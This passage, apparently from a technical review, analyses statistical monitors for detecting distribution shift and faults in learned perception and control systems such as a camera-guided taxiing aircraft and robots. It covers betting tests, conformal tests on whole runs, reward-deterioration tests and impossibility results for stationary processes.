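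Cao and colleagues also varied the threshold over the run. By default it starts at about 55 times its final value of 20. This schedule reduced the highest false-alarm rates on System 1 to 0.2% and 0.1%. Starting at about 7.4 instead speeds up detection but raises the false-alarm bound to 13.6%. The highest observed rates were then 11.4% with the maximum stake and 3.5% with the adaptive one.

They also tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. With faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 runs. Stopping the arm at the alarm reduced this to 19. Some faults pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence to raise an alarm. None of the 30 runs without a fault caused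 an alarm, but with so few runs the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9.5% at 95% confidence. The guarantee applies only if the robot's learned barrier was valid in fault-free runs, and no one proved that it was.

### When the monitor cannot see the state

All these results assume that the monitor observes the true state. On the robot, it read 134 physical quantities directly from the simulator, and Cao and colleagues leave partly observed systems to future work. On the aircraft, the monitor would naturally use the camera's estimate in place of the true position, but it could then miss a shift or raise a false alarm. After the camera mount slips, the estimates soon behave as they do in a healthy loop, so a barrier computed from them looks normal while the aircraft settles a metre off the centreline. In a healthy loop, noise in the estimates can make the barrier rise. If a perception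 error puts the estimate on the centreline when the aircraft is half a metre away, the next estimate will on average be further out.

Even with perfect position measurements, the aircraft needs a weaker condition. The function B = x²/2.25 reaches 1 at Boeing's limit of 1.5 metres. At a gain of 0.1, its expected next value is 0.81·B + σ²/2.25, where σ² is the variance of the random pushes. On the centreline B is 0, so it can only rise. Cao and colleagues mention that their method extends to conditions of the form E[B(x_{t+1}) | x_t] ≤ a·B(x_t) + b, which would cover this case with a = 0.81 and b = σ²/2.25. Such a condition bounds the probability of leaving the runway within a given time, but not the probability of ever leaving it.

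Unlike the shift tests discussed so far, the barrier test has a null that contains every combination of controller, sensor and runway for which the certificate's condition holds. Retuning the controller can therefore raise the chance of an alarm above α only if it makes that condition false, in which case an alarm is correct.

### What the object-tracking test assumes

*Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans, 2026) applies a betting test to consecutive video frames. A tracker follows an object through a video, and a score Q_t between 0 and 1 measures how well it is doing at frame t. The null hypothesis is that the expected score at every frame, given all earlier frames, is at least ε. At each frame, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1 + λ_t(ε − Q_t), so it grows when the score is below ε.

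This null allows any degree of similarity between neighbouring frames, but it requires the expected score to stay at ε or above even while another object briefly blocks the view. The null is false while the expected score is below ε, though an operator may not regard such a drop as a failure if the tracker usually recovers.

When no human has marked the object's true position, the test uses the tracker's own confidence. One such score divides the current peak of the tracker's response by its average over the last ten frames and caps the result at 1. The test then uses ε = 0.95. Because of the cap, random variation lowers the average score. If a healthy tracker's peak varied independently from frame to frame with a standard deviation above about 13% of its mean, the expected score would fall below 0.95 and the null would already be false. The score also returns to normal if the tracker locks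 firmly onto the wrong object.

Monroy Muñoz and colleagues smooth the scores with a moving average and argue that this doesn't violate the test's design, because the gambler may use past information freely. That is true for choosing λ_t, but if the smoothed score also replaces Q_t in the betting factor, the bet is no longer fair. Suppose each smoothed score is a quarter of the newest frame's score plus three quarters of the previous smoothed score. After a few bad frames, the next smoothed score is predictably low, even if the expected quality of the next frame is exactly ε. Independent scores with a mean of ε would have an autocorrelation of 0.75 after smoothing, and by the earlier exponent formula, a test with a nominal PFA of 5% would have an actual PFA of about 65%. Trackers that normally score well above ε are partly protected against these extra false alarms.

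### An ordinary spell of glare

Suppose calibration shows that the network makes an error in 5% of frames. This average combines an error rate of 32% in glare, which affects 10% of frames, with a rate of 2% otherwise. An engineer sets m = 0.05 and λ = 4. In glare, the log of the wealth changes on average by

0.32 × ln 4.8 + 0.68 × ln 0.8 = 0.35

per frame. A bet that starts with 1 at the beginning of a spell therefore typically passes 100 after about 13 frames, or 1.3 seconds, although nothing has changed since calibration. A smaller stake only postpones the alarm. With λ = 1 it takes about 26 frames.

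Outside glare, the wealth falls by about 17% per frame, so a single bet that began long ago may have too little wealth left to reach 100. An e-detector lacks this accidental protection because it starts new bets in every spell of glare. With A = 10,000, it typically raises an alarm within about 26 frames of glare. If glare lasts ten seconds at a time and returns every 100 seconds, the operator gets a false alarm about every 100 seconds, although the guarantee seemed to ensure an average of at least 1,000 seconds. The proof is correct, but it requires the conditional null, and the calibration average supports only a marginal one.

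Setting m = 0.32 makes the conditional null true both in glare and outside it. But the null would then still hold if the error rate in clear conditions rose tenfold, from 2% to 20%, so the test would have a probability of at most α of ever detecting the rise.

Widening the null can slow detection in a way that no better bet can prevent. For Markov chains with finitely many states, Sethi, Sagar and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data*, prove a lower bound on the expected detection time of any test that has a limited PFA and is certain to detect the change eventually. The bound depends on the law in the null that is hardest to distinguish from the true one. Suppose the sticky coin now repeats its last toss with probability 0.7, and the PFA must be at most 1%. If the null contains only a repeat probability of 0.9, any such test needs at least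 30 tosses on average. If the null contains every repeat probability from 0.8 upwards, it needs at least 163.

### Conditioning on the glare

The other remedy lets the limit vary with the conditions. The monitor uses m_t = 0.32 when the image shows glare and m_t = 0.02 when it doesn't. The proof still works because the monitor can measure the glare and fix both m_t and λ_t before it compares the network's estimate with the surveyed position. If the error rate in clear conditions rises from 2% to 10%, the wealth typically grows from 1 to more than 100 in about 55 frames with the best stake. With the invalid limit of 5%, this would take about 220 frames even with the best stake, so conditioning on glare makes the test faster as well as valid.

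However, the monitor must detect every condition that makes errors more likely. If it misses a period of glare and bets against a limit of 2%, its wealth typically passes 100 after about ten frames. Errors may also be more common on one side of the centreline, on a wet runway, or just after another error. Each of these conditions needs its own limit, and there could always be more of them. The residual tests have the same modelling problem, but it is milder here because the engineer only has to bound the mean of the next observation, not predict its whole distribution.

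A limit m_t that varies with the aircraft's position also allows the controller to change without causing false alarms. If someone lowers the gain and the aircraft spends more time far from the line, m_t rises with the expected error rate.

The limits need a safety margin. Suppose the true error rate in clear conditions is 2.5%, but the estimate from calibration data is 2%. A gambler who learns the best stake would typically multiply the wealth by 100 after about 13 minutes of clear frames. A fixed stake designed for a rise to 10% would normally lose money at the true rate of 2.5%, so it tolerates the calibration error better.

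### Harmless shifts and marginal guarantees

One can defend the high limit by arguing that a harmless shift should raise no alarm. If the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway even when 32% of estimates are wrong, a rise from 2% to 20% in clear conditions does no damage, and the test can safely ignore it. On this view, m should come from a safety analysis, not from calibration data. An alarm in glare would then be right whenever the error rate exceeds what the controller can tolerate, even if such glare is normal. Lin and Lee's argument for monitoring the safety property itself supports a similar view.

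Cao and colleagues' results show that a safety condition can also be broken without harm. In System 2 with the extra input, about 47% of runs led to an alarm at the default threshold, but none left the safe region. The alarms were correct because the certificate no longer held, but a certificate is only a sufficient condition for safety.

A more serious difficulty is that many guarantees concern the marginal law. The statistical guarantee based on 381 sampled runs, for example, covers the average over a particular mixture of conditions, not each condition separately. An ordinary spell of glare doesn't invalidate it, but a change in how often glare occurs may. If glare comes to affect 30% of frames, the overall error rate rises from 5% to 11%, although the rates with and without glare are still 32% and 2%. Every one-step condition still holds, so a test that conditions on glare isn't designed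 to detect this change, and neither is a test with m = 0.32.

The operator of an aircraft with such a guarantee must therefore also monitor the mixture of conditions. Glare may last for many frames or a whole run, so the share of glare frames in one run is poor evidence of how common glare has become.

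## Treating each run as one observation

A change in the frequency of glare shows up only across runs, so a test for it has to compare runs. The simplest way is to treat each complete run, or episode, as a single observation. The null hypothesis is then that the new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. Frames within a run may depend on one another in any way, whether through inertia, feedback or a lens that stays dirty throughout, so the engineer does not need to know φ or a mixing rate.

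Treating each run as one observation restores the false-alarm guarantee even for the CUSUM. Suppose an engineer records 999 healthy runs of 100 seconds and notes the highest CUSUM value in each. If the threshold is the tenth highest of these 999 values, the next healthy run has a 1% chance of exceeding it, because that run is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. The scores need not be normally distributed, and the alarm can still sound in the middle of a run.

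### The recency test

Luo and colleagues combine this idea with betting. Their monitor divides the past runs into a held-out set, a set of older runs and a set of more recent ones. It trains a neural network on pairs of images, one older and one more recent, to predict which is newer. When a new run arrives, the monitor pairs a random frame from it with a frame from a randomly chosen held-out run, and the network predicts which is newer. If nothing has changed, the network is right only half the time, however good it is.

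A correct guess multiplies the wealth by 2e/(1 + e) ≈ 1.46 and a wrong one by 2/(1 + e) ≈ 0.54, which average to 1. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 100, which keeps the PFA to at most 1%. After each guess, the new run joins the recent set and the network trains a little more, so it can learn to recognise new kinds of change.

The earliest possible alarm comes after 13 correct guesses in a row. If the network is right with probability s, the log of the wealth grows by s − 0.62 per run on average. At a success rate of 90%, the alarm typically takes about 16 runs. At 60%, the wealth shrinks and the test will probably never detect the shift. With the best stake for a 60% success rate, the test would detect the shift, but only after about 230 runs.

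### A gap in the proof

The published proof has two steps, and the second is invalid. The first step shows that if the runs are exchangeable, either order of the two frames is equally likely, so each guess is correct with probability ½. The second step treats the results of the guesses as exchangeable tosses of a fair coin and concludes from this that the wealth is a martingale. For a counterexample, suppose a single hidden coin toss decides whether all the guesses are right or all are wrong. Each result on its own is fair, and the sequence is exchangeable, but the wealth passes 100 after 13 runs with probability ½.

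Luo and colleagues misapply de Finetti's theorem in their proof. Under that theorem, an infinite exchangeable sequence of tosses behaves like independent tosses of a coin whose bias was drawn at random. The proof averages the next betting factor over all possible biases, as if the earlier guesses gave no information about the bias. In the counterexample, one correct guess guarantees that all later guesses are correct, so the next factor has an expected value of 1.46 instead of 1.

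The test needs each guess to be fair given all the earlier ones. This holds if the monitor pairs each new run with a held-out run that it has not already used as a partner or for training. Swapping the two runs then leaves the joint distribution of all the runs unchanged, and it changes neither the network nor any earlier result. Given the past, the new run is therefore equally likely to be either member of the pair, and the wealth is a test martingale.

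Reusing partners can break the guarantee. In the extreme case, the monitor pairs every new run with the same held-out frame, and the network always guesses that the brighter frame is newer. The first 13 guesses are all correct if the held-out frame is the darkest of 14, which has a 1 in 14 chance, or about 7%. With fresh partners, the chance of 13 correct guesses would be 1 in 8,192. In the long run, the network's success rate is the share of frames brighter than the held-out one. The wealth grows without limit if this share exceeds 62%, which happens in 38% of cases.

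Luo and colleagues pair each new run with a partner chosen at random from the held-out set, and they neither rule out reusing partners nor discuss it. In their nightfall experiment, 213 held-out runs were available to pair with up to 361 new ones. In the experiment without a shift, 200 reference runs were divided between training the network and pairing with up to 200 new runs. In both experiments, a test that ran to the end must have reused some partners.

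I suspect this did little harm. With 213 partners drawn at random, the long-run success rate of a fixed guessing rule has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of only about 2 percentage points, so 62% would be very unlikely. But if the network also trained on the partners it had already seen, it could recognise one that came back and guess right every time. Using fresh partners makes the guarantee exact, but uses up one stored run for every new one. A conformal test on whole runs does not deplete the record, because each new run is added to it.

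### Experiments with simulated and real runs

For the nightfall experiment, Luo and colleagues simulated 1,000 taxiing runs of about 30 images each, spread from morning to 10 pm. The reference runs ended at 5 pm, and the evening runs then arrived in time order. The table also covers the noise and new-airport experiments of Hindy and colleagues, in which the noise increased gradually. Each experiment had 100 trials:

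| Change | Mean iterations to alarm, recency test | Mean iterations to alarm, conformal test | Iterations until the aircraft starts leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightfall | 14.45 | 161.18 | about 96 |
| Sensor noise | 14.92 | 38.10 | about 105 |
| New airport | 21.73 | 62.80 | about 85 |

The 96 assumes evenly spaced evening runs, because the aircraft began to fail consistently at about 6:20 pm. The conformal test also missed nightfall in 34 trials, and its mean excludes those trials. The recency test never missed nightfall. The recency test's means for nightfall and noise are close to the minimum of 13, so the fixed stake limits its speed more than the network does. A gambler who staked everything on each guess could reach 100 after seven correct guesses, but would lose everything at the first wrong one.

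Hindy and colleagues ran 100 trials without a shift, each stopped after 200 samples, and saw no alarm from either method. Luo and colleagues had two false alarms in 300 trials without a shift, at runs 44 and 57. These results are consistent with the 1% bound but provide little evidence about flights in service. Luo and colleagues drew the reference and test runs at random from one pool of simulated mornings, which makes them exchangeable by construction. The trials therefore checked the implementation, not whether successive flights of a real aircraft are exchangeable.

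The loop was also partly open, because the controller steered by the aircraft's true position while Luo and colleagues recorded the images for the monitor. Perception errors therefore never affected later images. This setup made the comparison fairer by ensuring that the monitor could not detect a shift merely because the aircraft had left the runway.

Both groups also tested a robot that floats on a granite table and docks with a visual target. Luo and colleagues added a white strip to the target after every run, and the robot failed to dock at run 30. The recency test had raised an alarm at run 21, but the conformal test had raised none. Hindy and colleagues ran the robot 30 times from a new starting point, and the conformal test took 58.3 iterations on average to detect the change. With only 30 runs, some of those iterations must have come from the same run, so exchangeability between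 runs does not guarantee that the iterations are exchangeable.

### A test for falling rewards

The recency test uses only one frame from each run. The test in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg and Mannor, 2020) uses the whole run. In reinforcement learning, a system receives at every step a reward that measures how well it is doing. The test monitors the rewards of a trained system that no longer changes. It assumes that episodes (runs) are independent and identically distributed, but allows any dependence between the rewards within an episode.

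The engineer estimates the mean reward at each step and the T × T covariance matrix Σ from a set of reference episodes of T steps. The test statistic is a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights 1ᵀΣ⁻¹, where 1 is a vector of ones. The alarm sounds when the sum is too low. If the rewards are jointly normal and a fault lowers them all by the same amount, no other test with the same false-alarm probability is more likely to detect the fault.

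For example, suppose an episode has two independent steps whose rewards have variances of 1 and 100. If both rewards fall by 1, their plain sum falls by 0.2 of its standard deviation. The weighted sum gives the noisier step a hundredth of the other step's weight and falls by one standard deviation, so the signal is five times as strong. If a taxiing aircraft's scores had the same variance and autocorrelation throughout a long run, the weights would be nearly equal and the gain negligible.

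Greenberg and Mannor found very uneven variances in simulated control tasks. In a task where the controller keeps a pendulum upright, the variances of different steps differed by up to five orders of magnitude. A test on the plain mean reward did not detect even a tripling of the penalty for control actions, while the weighted tests always did, usually within a few episodes. However, the weighted sum may miss a decline if the fault lowers most rewards but slightly raises the heavily weighted ones, so Greenberg and Mannor recommend running several statistics side by side.

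The test can run before an episode ends, because after τ steps it can use the part of Σ for the first τ steps. This requires many tests, however. In the running-cheetah task, the monitor tested 40 times per episode for each of two lookback periods, or 4,000 times in 50 episodes. These tests overlap heavily, so dividing the false-alarm allowance by 4,000 would make the threshold far too strict.

Greenberg and Mannor instead set the threshold by resampling. Their procedure draws whole reference episodes at random, which preserves every dependence within an episode, and strings them together into an artificial healthy record. It then runs all the tests on that record and notes the smallest p-value. After many repetitions, it sets the threshold so that the smallest p-value falls below it in 5% of the artificial records. The 5% is approximate because the reference set is finite, but the observed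 false-alarm rates were close to it in all three tasks, over periods of 30 or 50 episodes. Here too, the simulator generated the healthy test episodes independently.

### Consecutive flights

Exchangeability is harder to defend for real flights. Suppose half of all runs are wet, each run has the same weather as the previous one with probability 0.9, and the held-out runs come from the whole year. A network can be right 70% of the time by picking the frame whose weather matches the previous run's as the newer one, and guessing when both frames show the same weather. The wealth then typically reaches 100 after about 58 runs, even though the weather is no different from the calibration year's.

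The engineer could remove this false alarm by pairing each new run with a held-out run in the same weather. But the test would no longer check whether wet runs have become more common, which was the reason for comparing whole runs.

Fleets make the problem worse. Luo and colleagues suggest that many robots could detect a rapid shift together, since each one supplies its own episode. That works for a software fault, but 20 aircraft flying on the same wet evening all fly in the same rain. If the network already classifies wet frames as newer, it is right 75% of the time, and the wealth passes 100 after about 36 flights, on the second wet evening in a row. Treating each evening as one observation would help, but an alarm would then take at least 13 evenings. In general, each observation has to cover a period longer than the most persistent condition the operator regards as normal.

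Wear has no natural end within a unit. As tyres age, each run differs slightly from the one before, so the order of the runs is informative from the start. An alarm raised by this wear is correct if the engineer calibrated only on new tyres, but false if the calibration covered tyres of every age. Some systems also fail to reset completely between episodes, such as the polymer plant's reactors, which retain residue.

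Updating the controller between runs breaks exchangeability even when the light, the camera and the runway stay the same. If engineers retune the gain after each flight using data from that flight, each run influences the next. Greenberg and Mannor rule this out by requiring a fixed policy. Engineers can restart the test after each logged update, but they then need new reference runs made with the new controller.

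Another option is to allow for a limited difference between calibration and service. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that calibration runs are independent and that the distribution of deployed runs lies within a known distance ε of the calibration distribution. The paper uses this assumption to predict, partway through a run, whether the run will meet its safety specification, but the assumption can also limit false alarms. If ε is a total variation distance, a threshold that 1% of calibration runs cross has a false-alarm probability of at most 1% + ε per run. Engineers rarely know ε exactly, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and ordinary changes in weather can make it large.

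### Delay counted in runs

Thirteen runs of 100 seconds contain 13,000 frames, and the recency test uses 13 of them. An aircraft whose camera mount slips by 1.5 metres reaches Boeing's limit in about three seconds, so the test offers no protection in that run. Luo and colleagues say they intend the alarm to guide decisions about later deployments, not to trigger an intervention during an episode.

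The test suits shifts that are slow to cause harm. Hindy and colleagues simulated a service life of 1,000 iterations in which the aircraft crashed if a shift went unrepaired for 45 iterations. Repairs prompted by the monitor prevented every crash, while maintenance every 50 or 100 iterations led to an average of 3.5 to 5.6 crashes. The monitor would not have prevented a crash that came within ten iterations of a fault, because it can't raise an alarm before the thirteenth.

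Using more of each run would shorten the detection delay. In the dirty-lens example, half of the score's variance is constant within a run. If the rest has φ = 0.9, a shift of one single-frame standard deviation equals 1.4 standard deviations of the mean of 1,000 frames. Without the lens effect, it would equal about 7, enough to stand out in a single run. The CUSUM with a threshold taken from 999 whole runs can detect a shift even sooner, but its 1% false-alarm probability applies to only one run.

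### Error budgets over many runs

If the runs are independent and each has a false-alarm probability of α, the chance of at least one false alarm in k runs is 1 − (1 − α)^k. A betting test that carries its wealth from run to run has a single allowance for all of them:

| Healthy runs | 1% per run | 0.1% per run | Betting test with a PFA of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | at most 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | at most 1% |
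| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | at most 1% |

The 5% per 30 episodes in Greenberg and Mannor adds up in the same way, to roughly 40% over 300 episodes.

The Bonferroni correction divides the total allowed false-alarm probability by the number of runs, and the runs need not be independent. To keep the total at 1% over 100 runs, each run may have a false-alarm probability of only 0.01%. Setting that threshold by ranks takes at least 9,999 reference runs, or almost 280 hours of taxiing. For an endless stream of runs, the engineer could allow run j a false-alarm probability of 0.01/(j(j + 1)), but by run 100 this requires about a million reference runs.

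False alarms are not independent across runs that share a reference set. Suppose the threshold is the highest CUSUM value in 99 reference runs, so the next healthy run has a 1% chance of a false alarm. At least one of the next 100 healthy runs will raise a false alarm if the highest value in all 199 runs is among the new ones. The chance of that is 100/199, or about 50%, whereas independent false alarms would give 63%. The 1% is an average over possible reference sets, and about one set in 20 would give a threshold that more than 3% of healthy runs exceed.

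Each additional monitor raises the bound on the overall probability of a false alarm. The input and output monitors of Hindy and colleagues each have a bound of 1%, so the probability that at least one raises a false alarm can be as high as 2%. Raising both thresholds to 200 brings the combined bound back to 1%, and an alarm then requires only one more correct guess, 14 in a row instead of 13. With a separate monitor on each of 20 aircraft, the threshold would need to be 2,000 to keep the combined bound at 1%, and an alarm would require 21 correct guesses in a row.

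Each restart after a repair or a controller update also begins a new bet with its own 1% chance of a false alarm. An operator who expects ten restarts can keep the total chance at 1% by starting each bet with a tenth of a unit and leaving the alarm threshold at 100 units. An alarm then takes at least 19 correct guesses.

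## What one run cannot show without an assumption

Every test described so far limits false alarms only under some assumption about the data. A short proof shows that no test can limit false alarms for every process whose statistics stay the same over time and still detect real changes within one run.

### Stationary and ergodic processes

A process is stationary if the joint distribution of a stretch of frames doesn't depend on when the stretch starts. For example, 100 frames starting at frame 1 have the same joint distribution as 100 frames starting at frame 5,000. The frames can depend on one another in any way that satisfies this condition.

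A process is ergodic if the frequency of every finite pattern in an endless run settles to a fixed number that is the same for every run. With the dirty lens, the errors are stationary but not ergodic, because their average differs between runs. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, stresses that stationarity and ergodicity do not limit how long the frequencies take to settle. Without such a limit, there is no general bound on a method's error after a given number of frames, even if the method is right in the long run.

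### A process that switches on its own

Suppose frames are drawn independently from a distribution P in clear light and from a distribution Q in glare. P and Q can differ by any amount. The process starts in clear light or glare with probability ½ each. Before each new frame, it switches to the other condition with probability 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of frames in the run. In a run of 1,000 frames, each spell of clear light or glare lasts 999 frames on average, or about 100 seconds.

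This process is stationary because the switching rule never changes, and ergodic because both laws keep recurring. If a test's null hypothesis includes every stationary process, any alarm it raises on this process is false.

A run of n frames has n − 1 opportunities to switch. The probability that it starts in P and switches exactly once is

½ · (n − 1) · 1/(n − 1) · (1 − 1/(n − 1))^(n−2) ≥ 1/(2e) ≈ 18%.

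When this happens, the switch is equally likely to come at any of the n − 1 opportunities. The record then has exactly the same distribution as one with a real, lasting change from P to Q at a random time. The test therefore raises an alarm with the same probability in both cases. Call this probability its average power. The false-alarm probability on the switching process is at least 1/(2e) times the average power, so if it must not exceed α,

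average power ≤ 2eα ≈ 5.4α.

At α = 1%, the test detects at most 5.4% of changes, compared with 1% for a rule that ignores the camera and raises an alarm in a random 1% of runs.

A regular schedule gives an even tighter limit. Suppose the process alternates between n − 1 frames of P and n − 1 frames of Q, and each run begins at a random point in this cycle. This process is also stationary and ergodic, and every run of n frames contains exactly one switch, which is equally likely to go in either direction. The power averaged over both directions is then at most α, no better than the random alarm's. The mixing coefficient β(g) of the irregular version falls exponentially, so restricting the null to mixing processes doesn't help unless the engineer also specifies how fast they mix.

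A bound on the average run length (ARL) runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a test kept its false-alarm probability within n frames to at most n/A, as an e-detector does, for every stationary process, and always detected a change from P to Q within d frames. If the change came at a random time in a run of n frames, the alarm would sound by the end of the run with probability at least 1 − d/n, so

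1 − d/n ≤ 2e·n/A.

Choosing n = A/(4e) shows that d is at least A/(8e), or about A/22. For A = 10,000, that is 460 frames, or 46 seconds. This minimum delay grows in proportion to A, whereas CUSUM's delay on independent data grows only with the logarithm of A.

### The same question for independent data

Ramdas (2026), in *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models*, gives the exact condition under which a test on independent data can limit the PFA and still be certain to detect every alternative. There must be a countable list of events, each involving a finite number of observations, such that every alternative gives at least one of them a higher probability than any law in the null gives it.

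For example, suppose the null contains every sensor that repeats one unknown reading forever, and the alternatives are all sensors with independent readings that vary. A single reading is not enough to distinguish them, but two readings never differ under the null and have some chance of differing under every alternative. Even a small difference in probability is enough, because the gambler can bet on one new block of observations after another. If the data have only countably many possible values, as any digital recording does, blocks of two observations are enough whenever a test exists.

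Ramdas proves that the same condition determines whether a test can detect changes when its false-alarm probability within n observations must stay below n/A. If the condition holds, the worst-case delay for each alternative need only grow with log A. Otherwise, at least one alternative has a worst-case delay of A/2 or more for every whole number A ≥ 3. This equivalence does not hold when only the ARL is bounded. In one of his examples, the condition fails, yet a rule with the required ARL has a worst-case delay of at most two observations. Like the coin-flipping rule in the first section, this rule raises many of its false alarms early.

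Repeated bets do not help in the same way against the switching process. Once the process enters Q, the following blocks also come from Q. These blocks strengthen the evidence that the light has changed but don't show whether the change is permanent or one of the process's ordinary spells in Q.

### Published impossibility results

The best-known result of this kind concerns two records instead of one. In *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, Ryabko (2008) studies the problem of deciding whether two independent binary sequences came from the same process. He proves that no procedure can do this for all B-processes, even if it only has to be right on average as the records become infinitely long. B-processes are those that finite-memory Markov processes can approximate arbitrarily closely in a certain strict sense. They are all stationary and ergodic, so the impossibility also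 holds for the larger class of all stationary ergodic processes.

The proof constructs a process on which a given procedure fails. At first, two runs look alike for long enough that the procedure nearly always outputs "same". Then a hidden switch, set independently in each run, starts to affect the output. With probability about one half, the runs then look different until the procedure changes its answer. Later the runs look alike again, until another switch, which takes even longer to show, starts to affect the output. The procedure therefore never converges to one answer.

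Ryabko's theorem holds even for procedures that don't limit their false alarms, but it gives no result for a record of a given length. The switching proof gives a number for a single record of n frames, but only for tests that limit false alarms on all stationary processes at once.

Ryabko's book contains a proof closer to the switching proof. A chain with states 0 and 1 is equally likely to start in either state and changes state with a small probability ε at each step. For two independent records of any fixed length, there are four combinations in which each record is all zeros or all ones, and the probability of each combination approaches 25% as ε approaches zero. A test that compares the records and has a false-alarm probability below 25% for every ε must therefore return "same" even when one record is all zeros and the other all ones.

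A camera that repeats one image forever also produces a stationary process. *Stationarity as a Path Property with Applications in Time Series Analysis* (2015) points out that if a test of stationarity rejects such a constant record, it raises a false alarm with probability 1 for the process that produced the record.

Some related problems do have solutions. Ryabko shows how to locate a change when an engineer already knows that the record contains exactly one. His method tries every split of the record, except those too close to either end, and compares how often each pattern occurs before and after. It chooses the split with the largest weighted difference. As the record grows, the error in the estimated location becomes a negligible fraction of the record's length. After an accident, investigators could use this method to search the log for the moment when a camera failed, although a monitor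 with the same data could not have decided whether anything had changed. The theorem does not specify how long the log must be.

For data with finitely many values, Ryabko also gives an exact criterion for when a test can keep its false-alarm probability below α at every sample size and eventually reject every stationary ergodic process outside the null. The null must contain the ergodic parts of every process that its members can approximate arbitrarily closely. The hypotheses that the data are independent draws from one distribution and that they form a Markov chain both meet this criterion. The hypothesis that two records come from the same process does not, because the slow chain in the example above approaches a mixture in which the records can differ.

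### Assumptions that escape the argument

The switching process is a problem because its spells last about as long as the run. If healthy conditions change much faster, a run with exactly one switch is very unlikely. For a run of 1,000 frames and α = 1%, the proof no longer limits the power once spells average less than about a sixth of the run. An engineer who knows that dependence fades well within the monitoring horizon can therefore get a valid guarantee, for example from the blocking bound.

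Ryabko warns that data cannot verify a mixing assumption against the general alternative of stationarity, and that such assumptions are hard to judge informally. A record can cast doubt on an assumed correlation time, for instance if glare expected to pass in ten seconds lasts ten minutes, but it cannot rule out a slower change that has not happened yet.

A correct model makes the null smaller. Sethi and colleagues can limit the PFA and still detect a change with certainty because their null contains only specified Markov chains, and they require the alternative to be distinguishable from all of them. They also assume that the chain is ergodic, which they call not very restrictive because a tiny adjustment makes any transition matrix ergodic. For monitoring, this is a reason for caution, because an ergodic chain can be so slow that it almost never leaves its current state during a run.

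A conditional null also excludes the switching process if glare raises the expected error above the limit m.

Many repeated runs can show whether switching is normal. Two are not enough, because the all-zeros and all-ones records could still come from one slow process. If a healthy aircraft behaves like the switching process, at least 18% of calibration runs start in clear light and end in glare after a single switch. A threshold that only 1% of calibration runs exceed will then be too high for most such switches to cause an alarm. If the calibration runs contain hardly any switches, the threshold can be low enough to detect one.

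### Estimating the correlation time from one run

Most research on learning the correlation time from data concerns Markov chains with finitely many states. A chain's mixing time is the number of steps after which its distribution is within ¼ of the long-run distribution in total variation, whatever state it started in. It depends mainly on the spectral gap γ*, which is 1 minus the second-largest absolute value among the transition matrix's eigenvalues. For a chain that alternates between clear light and glare in spells of several frames, the correlation between frames g steps apart is (1 − γ*)^g.

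*Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári, 2015) gave the first confidence interval for the mixing time that needs only one finite record and no knowledge of the chain's parameters. The interval applies to reversible chains, which look statistically the same when played backwards, and its width shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the length of the record.

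In a later version of the paper, Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues (2017) show that a record of about

1/(π*·γ*)

steps is enough to estimate γ* to within a constant factor, where π* is the long-run share of time in the rarest state. This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For the two-state light example, the formula equals the average length of a clear spell. If glare lasts ten seconds on average and affects 10% of frames, that is 900 frames, or 90 seconds. In practice the record has to cover many such spells. The 2015 analysis required about 1/(π*·γ*³) steps, which would be over 200 hours in this example.

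The improvement comes from thinning the record. A small gap is hard to estimate accurately, but the chain formed by every second, fourth or eighth frame has a larger one. The estimator keeps doubling the spacing until the estimated gap exceeds 0.31, then converts that estimate back to the gap for single frames.

The aircraft's motion is often not reversible, because its heading changes before its position does and a recording played backwards would show the opposite order. *Estimating the Mixing Time of Ergodic Markov Chains* (2019) covers non-reversible chains by estimating a "pseudo-spectral gap", which compares steps forwards in time with steps of the reversed chain. In *Improved Estimation of Relaxation Time in Non-reversible Markov Chains*, Wolfer and Kontorovich (2022) reduced the required record length to about 1 divided by the product of π* and this gap. For 100 equally common states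 and a gap of 0.01, that reduced the requirement from about 10 billion steps to 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms. Wolfer took another approach in *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024), building confidence intervals from how quickly different starting distributions become alike.

All these sample sizes depend on the gap and on how often the rarest state occurs, and the engineer knows neither beforehand. Hsu and colleagues prove that a short record can mislead any estimator of the gap, even for a two-state chain that mixes quickly. If the rarest state may occur as little as 0.1% of the time, then for any estimator based on 250 frames or fewer there is a chain with γ* of at least ½ for which the estimate is off by at least ⅛ with probability at least 37.5%. A record that short will often miss the rare state entirely, in which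 case it contains no information about how long the chain stays there.

Conditions that change slowly cause the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an aircraft taxis for an hour at ten frames a second without meeting any glare, and glare has the same small chance of starting at every frame. At 95% confidence, we can conclude only that clear spells last at least 20 minutes on average. The record contains no information about how long glare lasts once it starts, so the correlation time could be far longer than the hour of data.

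If the run never visits a state on the list, the estimator of Hsu and colleagues sets the gap to zero. But the list must be complete, and nobody has a complete list of everything that might affect a camera on a runway. More detailed lists also require more data. For some chains with d states, any method needs a record on the order of d·log(d)/γ* steps. With 1,000 combinations of position, light and surface, and the same gap as in the glare example, that is about 17 hours of taxiing, up to an unknown constant.

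Estimating mixing coefficients directly does not avoid the difficulty. Hsu and colleagues point out that the published convergence rates for such estimates depend on the unknown coefficients. They note that the problem is easier if one can restart the chain in any chosen state. An engineer can do this in a simulator, for example by starting many runs in glare and measuring how long the glare lasts, but the result depends on how the simulator models glare.
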